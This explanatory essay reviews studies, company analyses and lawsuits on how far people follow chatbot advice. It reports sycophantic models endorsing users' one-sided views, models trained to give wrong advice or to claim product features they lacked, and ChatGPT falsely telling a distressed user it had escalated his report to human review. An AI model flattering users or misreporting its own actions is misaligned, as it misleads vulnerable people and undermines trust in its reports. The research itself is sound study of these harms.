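Nobody in the Oxford trial had to act on the advice. Two to three weeks after people had a conversation with a chatbot, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked them what they had done, and reported the results in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The 2,302 participants were a representative sample of the UK population. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

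Each participant talked to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, about 16 percentage points more than the 59.5 per cent in the hobby group. People can easily answer yes to this question, because even trying a walking route that the chatbot mentioned counts as following its advice. All of these figures are self-reported.

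People were not much more careful when the matter was serious. Among those with the most severe problems, 62 per cent reported following the advice. The rate was also above 60 per cent for the highest-stakes advice, as rated by language models on how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming it was.

The researchers combined several questionnaires about mood and mental health into a single well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up the difference had disappeared, and neither group had a lasting gain. People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't, but this was just as true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something are more likely both to take advice and to feel better.

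It is hard to say whether or where the advice failed. One 20-minute conversation may be too little to change anyone's well-being, however good the advice. Openly harmful advice was rare. A filter blocked replies that looked harmful, and without it only 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen one. But nobody checked whether the advice suited each person's situation. The trial also had no comparison group that talked to a friend or to no one, so it can't show whether the advice was better than none.

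The trial gives some evidence about how much information the model needs. For half of the people who discussed a problem, the researchers gave GPT-4o each participant's personal details and answers to questions about the problem. In this half, 77.7 per cent followed the advice, against 73.6 per cent in the other half. Their well-being at the follow-up was also slightly higher, though no higher than the hobby group's. The extra information seems to have helped a little, but making people more likely to follow advice is an improvement only if the advice is good.

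### Being told one is right

A model can also take the user's side even when it has all the facts the user gave it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often this happens. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and models from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families, on three sets of messages. For each set, they took the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of what the user had done or planned to do, and calculated the share that approved.

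- On 3,027 general requests for advice, people approved 39 per cent of the time, and the models' rate was 48 points higher.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models approved 51 per cent of the time.
- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved 47 per cent of the time.

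The article's headline figure, that models affirmed users 49 per cent more often than humans did, seems to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. That would make it a gap in percentage points, and the models would then have approved about 87 per cent of the time on general requests.

The choice of material explains some of this gap. Readers had already condemned the writers of the forum posts, so the human rate there was zero by design. On the general requests, only 885 of a typical model's replies clearly approved or disapproved, and the rest did not count. The human answers came from popular Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), and columnists may be blunter than friends.

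The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had blamed them but GPT-4o had taken their side. They read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that the researchers had made either flattering or non-flattering. The flattering version approved of people about as often as leading commercial systems did.

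Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise, try to improve things or change their own behaviour. In the two experiments with imagined disputes, flattery raised people's sense of being in the right by 2.07 and 1.55 points and lowered their willingness to make amends by 1.34 and 1.04 points. The effects were smaller for people's own conflicts. Their sense of being in the right rose by 1.03 points, and their willingness to make amends fell by 0.49 points, or about a tenth. Whether the reply's style was warm or machine-like made no significant difference, and neither did telling people that a human had written it.

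People also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that participants rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, both in an imagined dispute and in the live conversations. Training a chatbot on user ratings can therefore teach it to flatter.

The imagined disputes are better evidence that flattery misled people, because other readers had already judged those disputes. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was in the right, and some participants may have owed no one an apology. The live experiment compared the two versions of the model only with each other, so the non-flattering version may have caused some of the gap by making people doubt themselves. The ratings measure what people were willing to do, which may differ from what they did when they next saw the other person.

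The fault in these experiments was in the model, because the researchers had built it to flatter. But users also give only one side of a quarrel, so only the model can bring up the other side. According to an exploratory analysis in the preprint, the flattering model's replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view. A chatbot that told the desk writer her husband had no right to doubt her could have represented his remark accurately but given it no weight.

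### Longer trials and newer models

Flattery may also affect whom people later ask for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal topics for three weeks with a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had no chatbot. They rated how inclined they were to ask an AI for advice, and how inclined they were to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale among people with the flattering chatbot than among those with the neutral one.

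The effect is small. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59 per cent of it, finding the conversations helpful for 48 per cent, and being in a good mood for 34 per cent. These figures add up to more than 100 because the explanations overlap. Becoming more certain did not explain the effect. This kind of analysis can't prove causation. But the researchers had made the chatbot more flattering, not more perceptive, so people can apparently feel better understood without the model understanding them any better.

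In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested whether a chatbot that knows more about its users has similar effects. They had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of their earlier conversations. For another group, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much newer model than GPT-4o, gave the chatbot a profile of each user based on a survey the user had filled in. The third group's chatbot received neither.

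Repeated use affected how competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect how people shared information and how receptive they were to advice, and the two kinds of personalisation had different effects. In a pilot with 119 people before the main trial, the chatbot sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers rewrote its instructions to stop this. Their research questions concerned closeness, reliance, disclosure and regret, so the trial provides little evidence about whether anyone's relationships improved.

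Some results do favour chatbots. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared advice from language models with the top-voted Reddit comments, in two studies with 210 participants in total. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. GPT-4o also beat GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, so people would not necessarily have done better with a newer model. But the experts ranked only the written advice, and the studies did not test what happens when people follow it. People in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also gave high ratings to replies that made them less willing to apologise.

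### Advice that is wrong on purpose

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, tested how well people catch a chatbot's bad advice about computer security. Fifteen people set up a work laptop with help from a chatbot, which gave sound advice for the first three of five tasks. For the last two, the researchers secretly switched to a version of Llama 3.2 that they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters or turning off the screen lock.

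Eight of the 15 participants followed all the bad advice, and four followed some of it. Participants were most suspicious of the advice on encryption and screen locks, which clashed with what they knew. Most accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's reason, that one program might catch what another missed, fitted what they already believed.

With so few participants, the share of people who would follow at least some of the advice could plausibly be anywhere from about half to over 90 per cent. The experiment had no comparison group, and people couldn't look anything up online. Some of the written tasks told participants to act on the chatbot's advice, so a few may have been obeying the researchers. Still, the failure clearly involved both the model, which the researchers had corrupted, and the participants, most of whom didn't stop it from doing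 damage. The researchers had written the tasks, so the description wasn't missing anything important.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with more people and stronger models in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser that tried to persuade them of an answer. In the first three experiments, the participants were students and the adviser was GPT-4.5, a 2025 model that OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told it which answer to argue for, whether or not that answer was correct.

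During the first four discussions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer. Some people would switch anyway, so they estimated a baseline:

chance of switching = (1 − c) / 2

Here c is the person's confidence in their first answer, from 0 to 1. Someone who is completely unsure would switch half the time, while someone who is certain would never switch by chance.

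| Fifth question | Told the right answer after each discussion? | Switched if the adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: unsure of their answer | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2: unsure of their answer | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Experiment 3: sure of their answer, and correct | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| Experiment 3: sure of their answer, and correct | No | 38% | – | 48% |

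When participants found out the right answer after each discussion, they relied less on an adviser that had misled them. Without that feedback, its record made no significant difference. The third experiment is the most striking, because people were on average 95 per cent confident in a correct answer and the baseline for switching was only about 3 per cent. Almost half of those who had a consistently wrong adviser and no feedback still gave up the correct answer. (The 38 per cent who switched for the reliable adviser are not significantly fewer.)

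Conversation made people more likely to switch to the adviser's answer. In the third experiment, 42 per cent did so after a conversation, compared with 17 per cent when the adviser only stated the answer. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with getting people to switch.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5, from August 2025, with human advisers. The advisers were other participants with no special expertise, and the researchers had also told them which answer to defend. Everyone received feedback. Across all discussions, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83 per cent of the time and the human adviser's 65 per cent. A good record helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. On the final question, 90 per cent of people switched to GPT-5's answer if it had always been right, against 55 per cent if it had been right half the time. For human advisers,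 the figures were 51 and 45 per cent.

In these experiments, participants and models both saw the whole question, and the models were wrong because the researchers had told them to be. The participants' errors therefore came from how they used the replies. Ordinary chatbots are not instructed to defend false answers, so the percentages don't show how often people are misled in daily life. People also don't accept all the advice they get from AI. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice when an AI justified it badly.

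People were also better at resisting false claims about things they felt they knew. In the first two experiments, participants were usually confident of their answer to the first question they discussed. On that question, the adviser won people over 84 per cent of the time when it argued for the truth and 57 per cent when it argued for a falsehood. The difference disappeared on the final question, which participants knew least about. The desk writer might catch a false statement about her manager but miss one about her notice period.

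She would also have trouble getting the kind of feedback that helped the students. She would discover a chatbot's mistake about the notice period when she handed in her letter, but if she resigned on its advice, she would never find out how the next few months would have gone if she had stayed.

People also didn't learn from the feedback why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, students whose adviser had misled them four times in a row noticed that it was often incorrect. On average, they rated the likelihood that it had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 and the likelihood that someone had instructed it to argue for wrong answers at 5.9.

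## Conversation records and court cases

Records of ordinary conversations include people who could lose a job or a marriage, which was true of few people in the experiments. Some keep writing to the same chatbot for months. The records also include people who become more and more delusional, which no ethics committee would let researchers watch for a month. Companies store so many conversations that they can find harms too rare to show up in a trial of 2,000 people.

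The records leave a lot out, though. A company analyst with access to the desk writer's conversation could read her message, the reply and perhaps "I've handed in my letter". But they couldn't find out from it whether the manager knew who had reported him, how she was doing six months later, or whether she would have resigned anyway.

### How many people ask for advice

More than a quarter of American adults, and nearly 40 per cent of those under 50, use chatbots for personal, emotional or social purposes, according to a study mentioned in the Harvard podcast episode *When lonely hearts turn to AI*. These figures include people who only want company.

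Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives a narrower count. The company took a million conversations with its chatbot Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered out repeat users, which left about 639,000. It then used a model to find the conversations in which people asked what they themselves should do. There were about 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent. Health accounted for 27 per cent of them, careers for 26, relationships for 12 and money for 11.

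The two figures are compatible, because someone who mostly uses a chatbot to write code may ask it about their marriage once a year, and a random sample of conversations would probably miss that. Claude's users also aren't typical of the public. Of those who asked for guidance, 22 per cent mentioned also turning to family, friends, professionals or other sources. Some said they asked Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, so they might otherwise have had no advice.

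### What the companies found in their own records

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from Anthropic and two outside institutions, looked for conversations that could weaken a user's judgement or autonomy. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 and rated their potential for three kinds of harm. A conversation might distort a user's beliefs, as when a chatbot agrees that her manager is out for revenge. It might replace her moral judgement, as when she asks whether her husband is a bad man and accepts the chatbot's verdict. Or it might take over her actions, as when she sends a resignation letter that the chatbot wrote and that doesn't say what she would have wanted to say.

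One model discarded conversations with no bearing on these harms, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers found that more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of people's. This is a lenient test for rare cases, since rating a moderate conversation as severe would still pass.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) measured how many ChatGPT users showed signs of acute distress or unusual attachment in a given week.

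| Source | Pattern | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude flatters or agrees too readily | Conversations asking for guidance | 9% |
| Anthropic | The same | Guidance on relationships | 25% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Conversations on relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Severe potential to distort beliefs | All conversations | 0.076% |
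| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | All conversations | 0.048% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Signs that the user had acted against their own values | All conversations | 0.018% |
| OpenAI | Possible signs of psychosis or mania | Weekly users | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | Weekly users | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Possible heightened attachment to ChatGPT | Weekly users | 0.15% |

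The shares range from a quarter to less than a thousandth, largely because the companies counted different things. About 40 per cent of the December conversations were about software, where the potential for harm was low, so an average over all conversations is a poor measure of the risk to someone asking about a marriage.

OpenAI's first two rates are small, but with 800 million weekly users they come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. These figures show that people in distress write to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT caused the distress. They are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges. One reason is that false positives can outnumber real cases when a condition is rare. If one person in 10,000 has a condition, a test that detects every case but wrongly flags 1 per cent of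 everyone else would flag about 100 people without the condition for every one who has it.

The December study shows more about how conversations go wrong. When Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, it usually did so by endorsing what the user already thought, and it seldom made things up. The most common subject was what another person thought or felt, which is what the desk writer wants to know about her manager. Users typically asked for confirmation, got it and built on it, so their claims often grew during the conversation. Anthropic's guidance study found a similar problem in relationship advice, where Claude, after hearing only one side, sometimes agreed that the other person was in the wrong. One of Anthropic's examples of sycophancy is telling someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call".

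A few conversations show what people did next. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Others ended relationships or confronted people because of conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still believed the theories. These counts leave out anyone who regretted a message but never told Claude, so Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher.

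The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which a user had adopted a distorted belief. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, and these users had often expressed regret. A company may therefore learn about harm from ratings only when the user has noticed it. Between late 2024 and late 2025, conversations with potential for harm became more common among those rated, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, the users or people's willingness to confide had changed.

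All three analyses are by companies studying their own products, since outsiders can't usually see the conversations. Anthropic also used Claude models to judge Claude's replies, and a model that tends to flatter people may fail to detect flattery in the replies it grades. Both companies used their findings to report progress. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in a difficult test on relationships, and OpenAI says that an update cut unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. OpenAI defined a satisfactory reply with help from clinicians, who agreed with one another about particular replies only 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

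### How often people question a reply

Outside researchers can study some conversations because users shared them publicly or agreed to their collection. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) analysed 489,283 replies from chatbots including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, each paired with the user's next message. They used a language model to label whether the user checked the reply ("What is your source?"), challenged it by offering a correction, or accepted it by carrying on.

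In about 369,000 of the pairs, the user was responding to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. Users checked or challenged it 28.7 per cent of the time. But in the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users did so more than 70 per cent of the time.

The replies often sounded as if they had evidence behind them. About 32 per cent mentioned research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3 per cent included a web address. The first figure is probably too high, because a small check found that only about two-thirds of the replies counted as mentioning an authority did so. The second may be too low, because some links may have been lost when users exported the conversations. With only the first figure corrected, replies that mentioned an authority still outnumbered those with a web address by about 16 to 1.

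The study can't show how carefully people treat personal advice. It leaves out any reply that the user didn't answer, so someone who was advised to resign and did so without writing back would not be counted. Someone who checked the advice with a lawyer and then continued the chat would count as accepting it. One person reviewed a sample of the labels and agreed with 89 per cent of the "checking" labels and 92 per cent of the "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model had missed.

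Questioning a reply doesn't always improve it. In the guidance conversations Anthropic studied, Claude was sycophantic 18 per cent of the time when people pushed back and 9 per cent when they didn't. Anthropic thinks the pressure itself is part of the cause, though people may also push back most in the heated quarrels where Claude tends to flatter them anyway. A user who repeatedly asks the same chatbot whether it is sure may only be revealing which answer they want.

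### Allan Brooks's complaint

Allan Brooks did ask ChatGPT whether it was telling the truth. For nearly a month in 2025 it had encouraged him to believe that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, read the transcripts with Brooks's permission. They run to over a million words. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, describes what happened once Brooks realised that ChatGPT had misled him:

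1. Brooks wrote that OpenAI needed to hear about this immediately. ChatGPT answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now".
2. He asked whether that was true. ChatGPT told him that his distress had automatically triggered an internal flag, and that it had also triggered one manually.
3. A few hours later he asked about the status of his report. ChatGPT replied that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as "a high-severity incident".

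OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether any automatic system had flagged the conversation.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team. The first substantive answer explained how to change what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. When he objected, he got a general message about chatbots making mistakes. A third attempt, with files of excerpts, was no more successful. People presumably wrote at least some of the replies, so people can miss the point of a message too.

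ChatGPT's replies fitted the situation Brooks described quite well. He was distressed and wanted the company to know what had happened, and a good customer-service agent might have written the same replies. But ChatGPT got its own situation wrong. To answer correctly, it needed to represent which tools it had and keep track of what it had done with them. A human agent who says "I've escalated it" normally remembers doing so. ChatGPT's only record of an escalation may have been its own earlier sentence, which was part of the text it continued when Brooks asked for news.

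The transcript fits several explanations. The model may have lacked information about the product, because its training text may not have described the tools that version had. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features, which would help if this was the problem. Or the model may have had the information but produced a reassuring reply anyway. It might even have intended to mislead Brooks, though that would require an aim as well as a false statement. A tester could separate the first two explanations by asking the same version, in a calm conversation, whether it can refer a chat to staff. If it answered no in that conversation but yes to someone in Brooks's state of mind, it would have had the information and failed to use it.

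ChatGPT may still have represented some of Brooks's situation correctly despite its false claim, because a person can misjudge their own powers and still read someone else's situation well. But the claim shows that a chatbot's account of what it is doing needs to be checked elsewhere. Brooks checked twice with ChatGPT, and both times it gave him more detail about a report that didn't exist. Someone less persistent might have stopped there, believing that help was on its way. Another distressed user, who later died, thought ChatGPT was passing his messages to OpenAI's executives, according to Adler.

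Brooks's transcripts come from a single extreme case, which people studied because it went so badly. They can't show how often ChatGPT made such claims in 2025 or whether current versions still do.

### The lawsuits and where they stand

Brooks later sued OpenAI. His case is one of twelve that a California court has grouped together. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists it with the best known of them, Raine v. OpenAI.

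Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT, which he had first used for schoolwork, made him psychologically dependent on it, encouraged him to keep his thoughts from his family and helped him plan his death. According to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025), their main claims are that OpenAI designed the product defectively, gave no proper warning, acted negligently and broke California's unfair competition law.

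OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company at least partly blames Raine's "misuse" of the product and says he broke terms of service that forbid asking about self-harm. It also says that the family's extracts from his conversations lack context, and that he told ChatGPT his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it. The logs the company submitted are sealed.

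In February 2026, the court granted the request to group the twelve cases. Five of the eight cases discussed in the original request were about deaths, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The litigation was still at an early stage a year after the Raines filed their suit. In August, a judge was still deciding which lawyers would lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

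In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, alleges that ChatGPT had confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. In April 2026 the judge let the suit continue alongside one that his mother's estate had brought in state court, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge decided only whether both suits could run at once, not whether ChatGPT was to blame.

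More suits followed in October 2026, when the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI separately but in coordination (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). That month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy also alleged that ChatGPT had in effect practised medicine without a licence by designing a schedule for reducing the drug that kept her alive (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their allegation concerns what ChatGPT did, so the licensing claim might succeed even if ChatGPT had understood epilepsy very well.

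### Whether the chatbot has to understand anything

In CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*, Adam Raine's mother says ChatGPT "knew he was suicidal with a plan". The family's main legal claims don't require a court to find that ChatGPT knew this. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for harm from a defective product however careful it was. In California, a design can count as defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Negligence depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so what the company knew or should have foreseen matters more.

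The Raines allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90 per cent confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age. A system that flags messages can be separate from the model that writes the replies. If the allegation is true, OpenAI could therefore have had a warning of the danger even if the model writing to him understood nothing. The allegation would not establish whether anyone at the company saw the flags.

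In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, a victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT, which the accused gunman had used, either "defectively failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to spot the danger, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The two possibilities imply quite different things about the model, but she blames OpenAI either way. In November 2026 the company asked a federal court to dismiss several amended suits over the shooting, arguing that established law doesn't recognise such claims, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

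Intent matters more in some of the newer cases. IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that three suits filed in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old boy, include claims of deliberate aid and encouragement of suicide. The defendant is a company, so the plaintiffs would presumably have to show that it or its staff acted deliberately. Evidence that the model had a goal, under any of the philosophers' accounts of intention, wouldn't by itself show that.

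Causation may be the hardest part for the plaintiffs to prove, because the court has to ask whether the death would have happened without ChatGPT, and conversation records can't show that. A court can hear from relatives and doctors and order a company to hand over internal documents, so it can learn much more about the situation than an analyst with a transcript. But it can't observe the same person's life without the chatbot.

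The lawsuits also raise the question of how far a company can tell people not to rely on its product. OpenAI cites a term of service under which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT's output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". That general term is hard to reconcile with specific assurances, such as ChatGPT telling Brooks that his report was awaiting human review.

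## What justifies relying on advice, under each view of understanding

A company can disclaim reliance on its product, but people still have to decide when relying on it is reasonable. In a 1986 paper, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished reliance from trust, using the example of Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, Baier wrote, they might have felt disappointed, but he wouldn't have let them down. Trust, on her account, is reliance on another person's good will. Someone who trusts another person gives them power over something she cares about, so they can betray her in a way that an inaccurate clock can't.

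Reliance and trust therefore need different evidence. To rely on a website about employment law, the desk writer needs reason to think it is usually right about questions like hers, even if it has no good will towards anyone. To trust her sister, she needs reason to think her sister would tell her something unwelcome, keep a secret and own up to a mistake. She can have that trust even if her sister knows very little about employment law.

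### What testimony requires of a speaker

Much advice reaches people as testimony, meaning they believe something because someone told them. Philosophers who follow David Hume hold that a hearer needs evidence that the speaker tends to be right. Those who follow Thomas Reid hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is reason for doubt, much as people believe their eyes. Reid's rule is plausible among people who share a way of life and have reputations to lose. Extending it to chatbots would require a further argument, so Hume's demand for evidence is the safer starting point.

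In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) report the common idea that sincere testimony requires a speaker to believe the claim and intend to communicate it. They doubt that chatbots do either.

An example from the philosopher Jennifer Lackey casts doubt on the first condition. A schoolteacher rejects the theory of evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because she thinks it is her duty. Her pupils seem to learn the facts from her, even though she doesn't believe them, because the textbook and her sense of duty reliably connect her statements to the truth. A chatbot's statements could have such a connection too, through the texts it learned from or the documents it retrieves.

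Richard Moran, another philosopher, thinks this leaves out what is special about being told something. A speaker who tells a friend "You won't lose your pension" gives her his word and takes responsibility for the truth of what he says. If Moran is right, someone who learns a fact from a chatbot may still know it, but the chatbot has given no assurance that it is true.

### Indifference to truth

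Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces "bullshit" even when its answers are correct, because its developers designed it to produce convincing text. They were using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1986 definition of bullshit as speech by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth to hide it. They call it hard bullshit if the speaker intends to mislead people about what it is doing, and soft bullshit if it doesn't. The claim about soft bullshit doesn't depend on whether chatbots have minds, since a program without intentions can't intend to tell the truth.

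Fisher (2024) worries that accusing chatbots of bullshitting is a category error. The wind has no concern for truth either, but nobody accuses it of bullshitting when it whistles "shhh" through the trees, because it isn't saying anything. She proposes a definition of bullshitting that a mindless machine could meet: answering a factual question without first assessing the answer for truth. She argues that chatbots can do this but don't have to. In October 2023, ChatGPT gave her a detailed story about the former prime minister John Major falling into a pond. A month later, the same prompt produced a reply that it knew of no such incident. She took this as a sign that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. Two replies can also differ by chance, so the example illustrates her point but doesn't prove it.

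Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, argues that Fisher's reply and two other replies don't fully answer the original argument, and draws on theories of what artefacts are for. In Larry Wright's theory, a thing's function is roughly the effect that explains why it is there. If companies keep chatbots running because people find their answers useful, partly because the answers are often right, then giving right answers could be part of a chatbot's function.

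When someone is deciding whether to rely on a chatbot's reply, the chatbot's attitude to truth matters less than whether the reply would have been different if the facts had been different. People can rely on a thermometer, which has no attitude to truth, because its reading changes with the temperature.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of dependence in a virtual shop where a small Llama model advised customers. Each customer wanted a certain feature, such as 5G on a phone. The researchers told the model that the cheapest product had the feature, that it didn't, or neither. They compared the model's claims before and after training that rewarded it for users' immediate satisfaction.

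| The model's information about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three cases were equally common, so before the training the model's own information supported 73 per cent of its "yes" answers (87.5 out of 120.2). After the training it supported 39 per cent, hardly better than the 33 per cent that a model would get by always answering "yes". The model's "no" answers became much rarer but were about as well supported as before, at 75 per cent before the training and 79 per cent after it. A customer could therefore still rely on the model's "no" answers, but no longer on its "yes" answers.

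Liang and colleagues also compared the model's claims with what it seemed to believe, using an index:

BI = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the probability the model gives a statement in a multiple-choice question and whether it makes that statement to the customer. The index is near 0 if the model's claims follow its beliefs, or if it consistently lies, since its claims then still depend on its beliefs, but in reverse. The index is near 1 if its claims are unrelated to its beliefs. The training raised the index by about 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had mainly become less committed to reporting the facts, rather than confused about them.

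The models are old and small, and an answer to a multiple-choice question is only a rough measure of belief. Still, the experiment shows a problem with calling all chatbot output bullshit. That label would apply equally to the model before and after the training, even though a sensible customer would stop relying on its "yes" afterward.

### Make-believe speakers

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, gives another explanation of how people can learn from a program that tells them nothing in the ordinary sense. On this view, a chatbot's sentences are "literally meaningless but fictionally meaningful". The user plays a game in which a character answers questions, and the text on the screen is a prop. Some games of this kind teach people about the real world. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot can imagine Italy as a boot and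 find Crotone on a map.

People already "ask" a calculator for a sum and it "answers", and the philosopher Ernest Sosa calls an instrument reliable if it would tend to answer such questions correctly. Mallory thinks each chatbot needs its own assessment of how reliable its data is, how much the program distorts that data and whether it favours true sentences over false ones.

Mallory doesn't claim that every user is playing a game. Some users believe that someone is there, and Allan Brooks seems to have believed that ChatGPT had reported his case. Stone and Stojnić also dispute the claim that the sentences are literally meaningless. But both sides of that dispute can decide whether to rely on a sentence in the same way, by asking how often the process that produced it gets such things right.

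The comparison with instruments works best for questions whose answers someone could look up or measure, such as how much notice the desk writer's contract requires. When she asks whether to resign, a chatbot has no similar fact to report, because the answer depends partly on what she wants from her life.

Make-believe also fails for apologies. When Magnus and colleagues told Microsoft Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130, it replied that it was really sorry and that "Your trust is important to me". A user who makes believe that "Your notice period is four weeks" is an assertion gets a claim she can check against her contract, but making believe that "I'm sorry" is an apology only adds to the fiction about the chatbot. Magnus and colleagues allow that apologies could carry information, as a warning light does, if a chatbot apologised only for real mistakes and more profusely for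 worse ones. So make-believe can support reliance on a chatbot, but not what Baier meant by trust.

### Authority without accountability

Mikros, a professor at Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Qatar, describes a widely shared video in which an AI assistant repeatedly recommended divorce to people with marital problems, even after prompts that included Islamic teaching. He blames training texts that favour individual choice over duties to a family or community, and safety rules that favour leaving over staying. His article is an opinion piece about one video, and he accepts that divorce is sometimes the right answer. He objects more broadly that chatbots have "authority without accountability", whereas a therapist, imam or priest answers to a tradition, a community and the couple, who will remember the advice.

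Accountability gives people someone to blame, but it also gives an adviser a reason to be careful, which is some evidence that the advice is good. A company that could lose a lawsuit has a reason to be careful too, but it is concerned with its users as a group and may accept some errors that are terrible for one couple. An accountable adviser can also be wrong, and some communities hold their counsellors to account for whether they give the expected answer.

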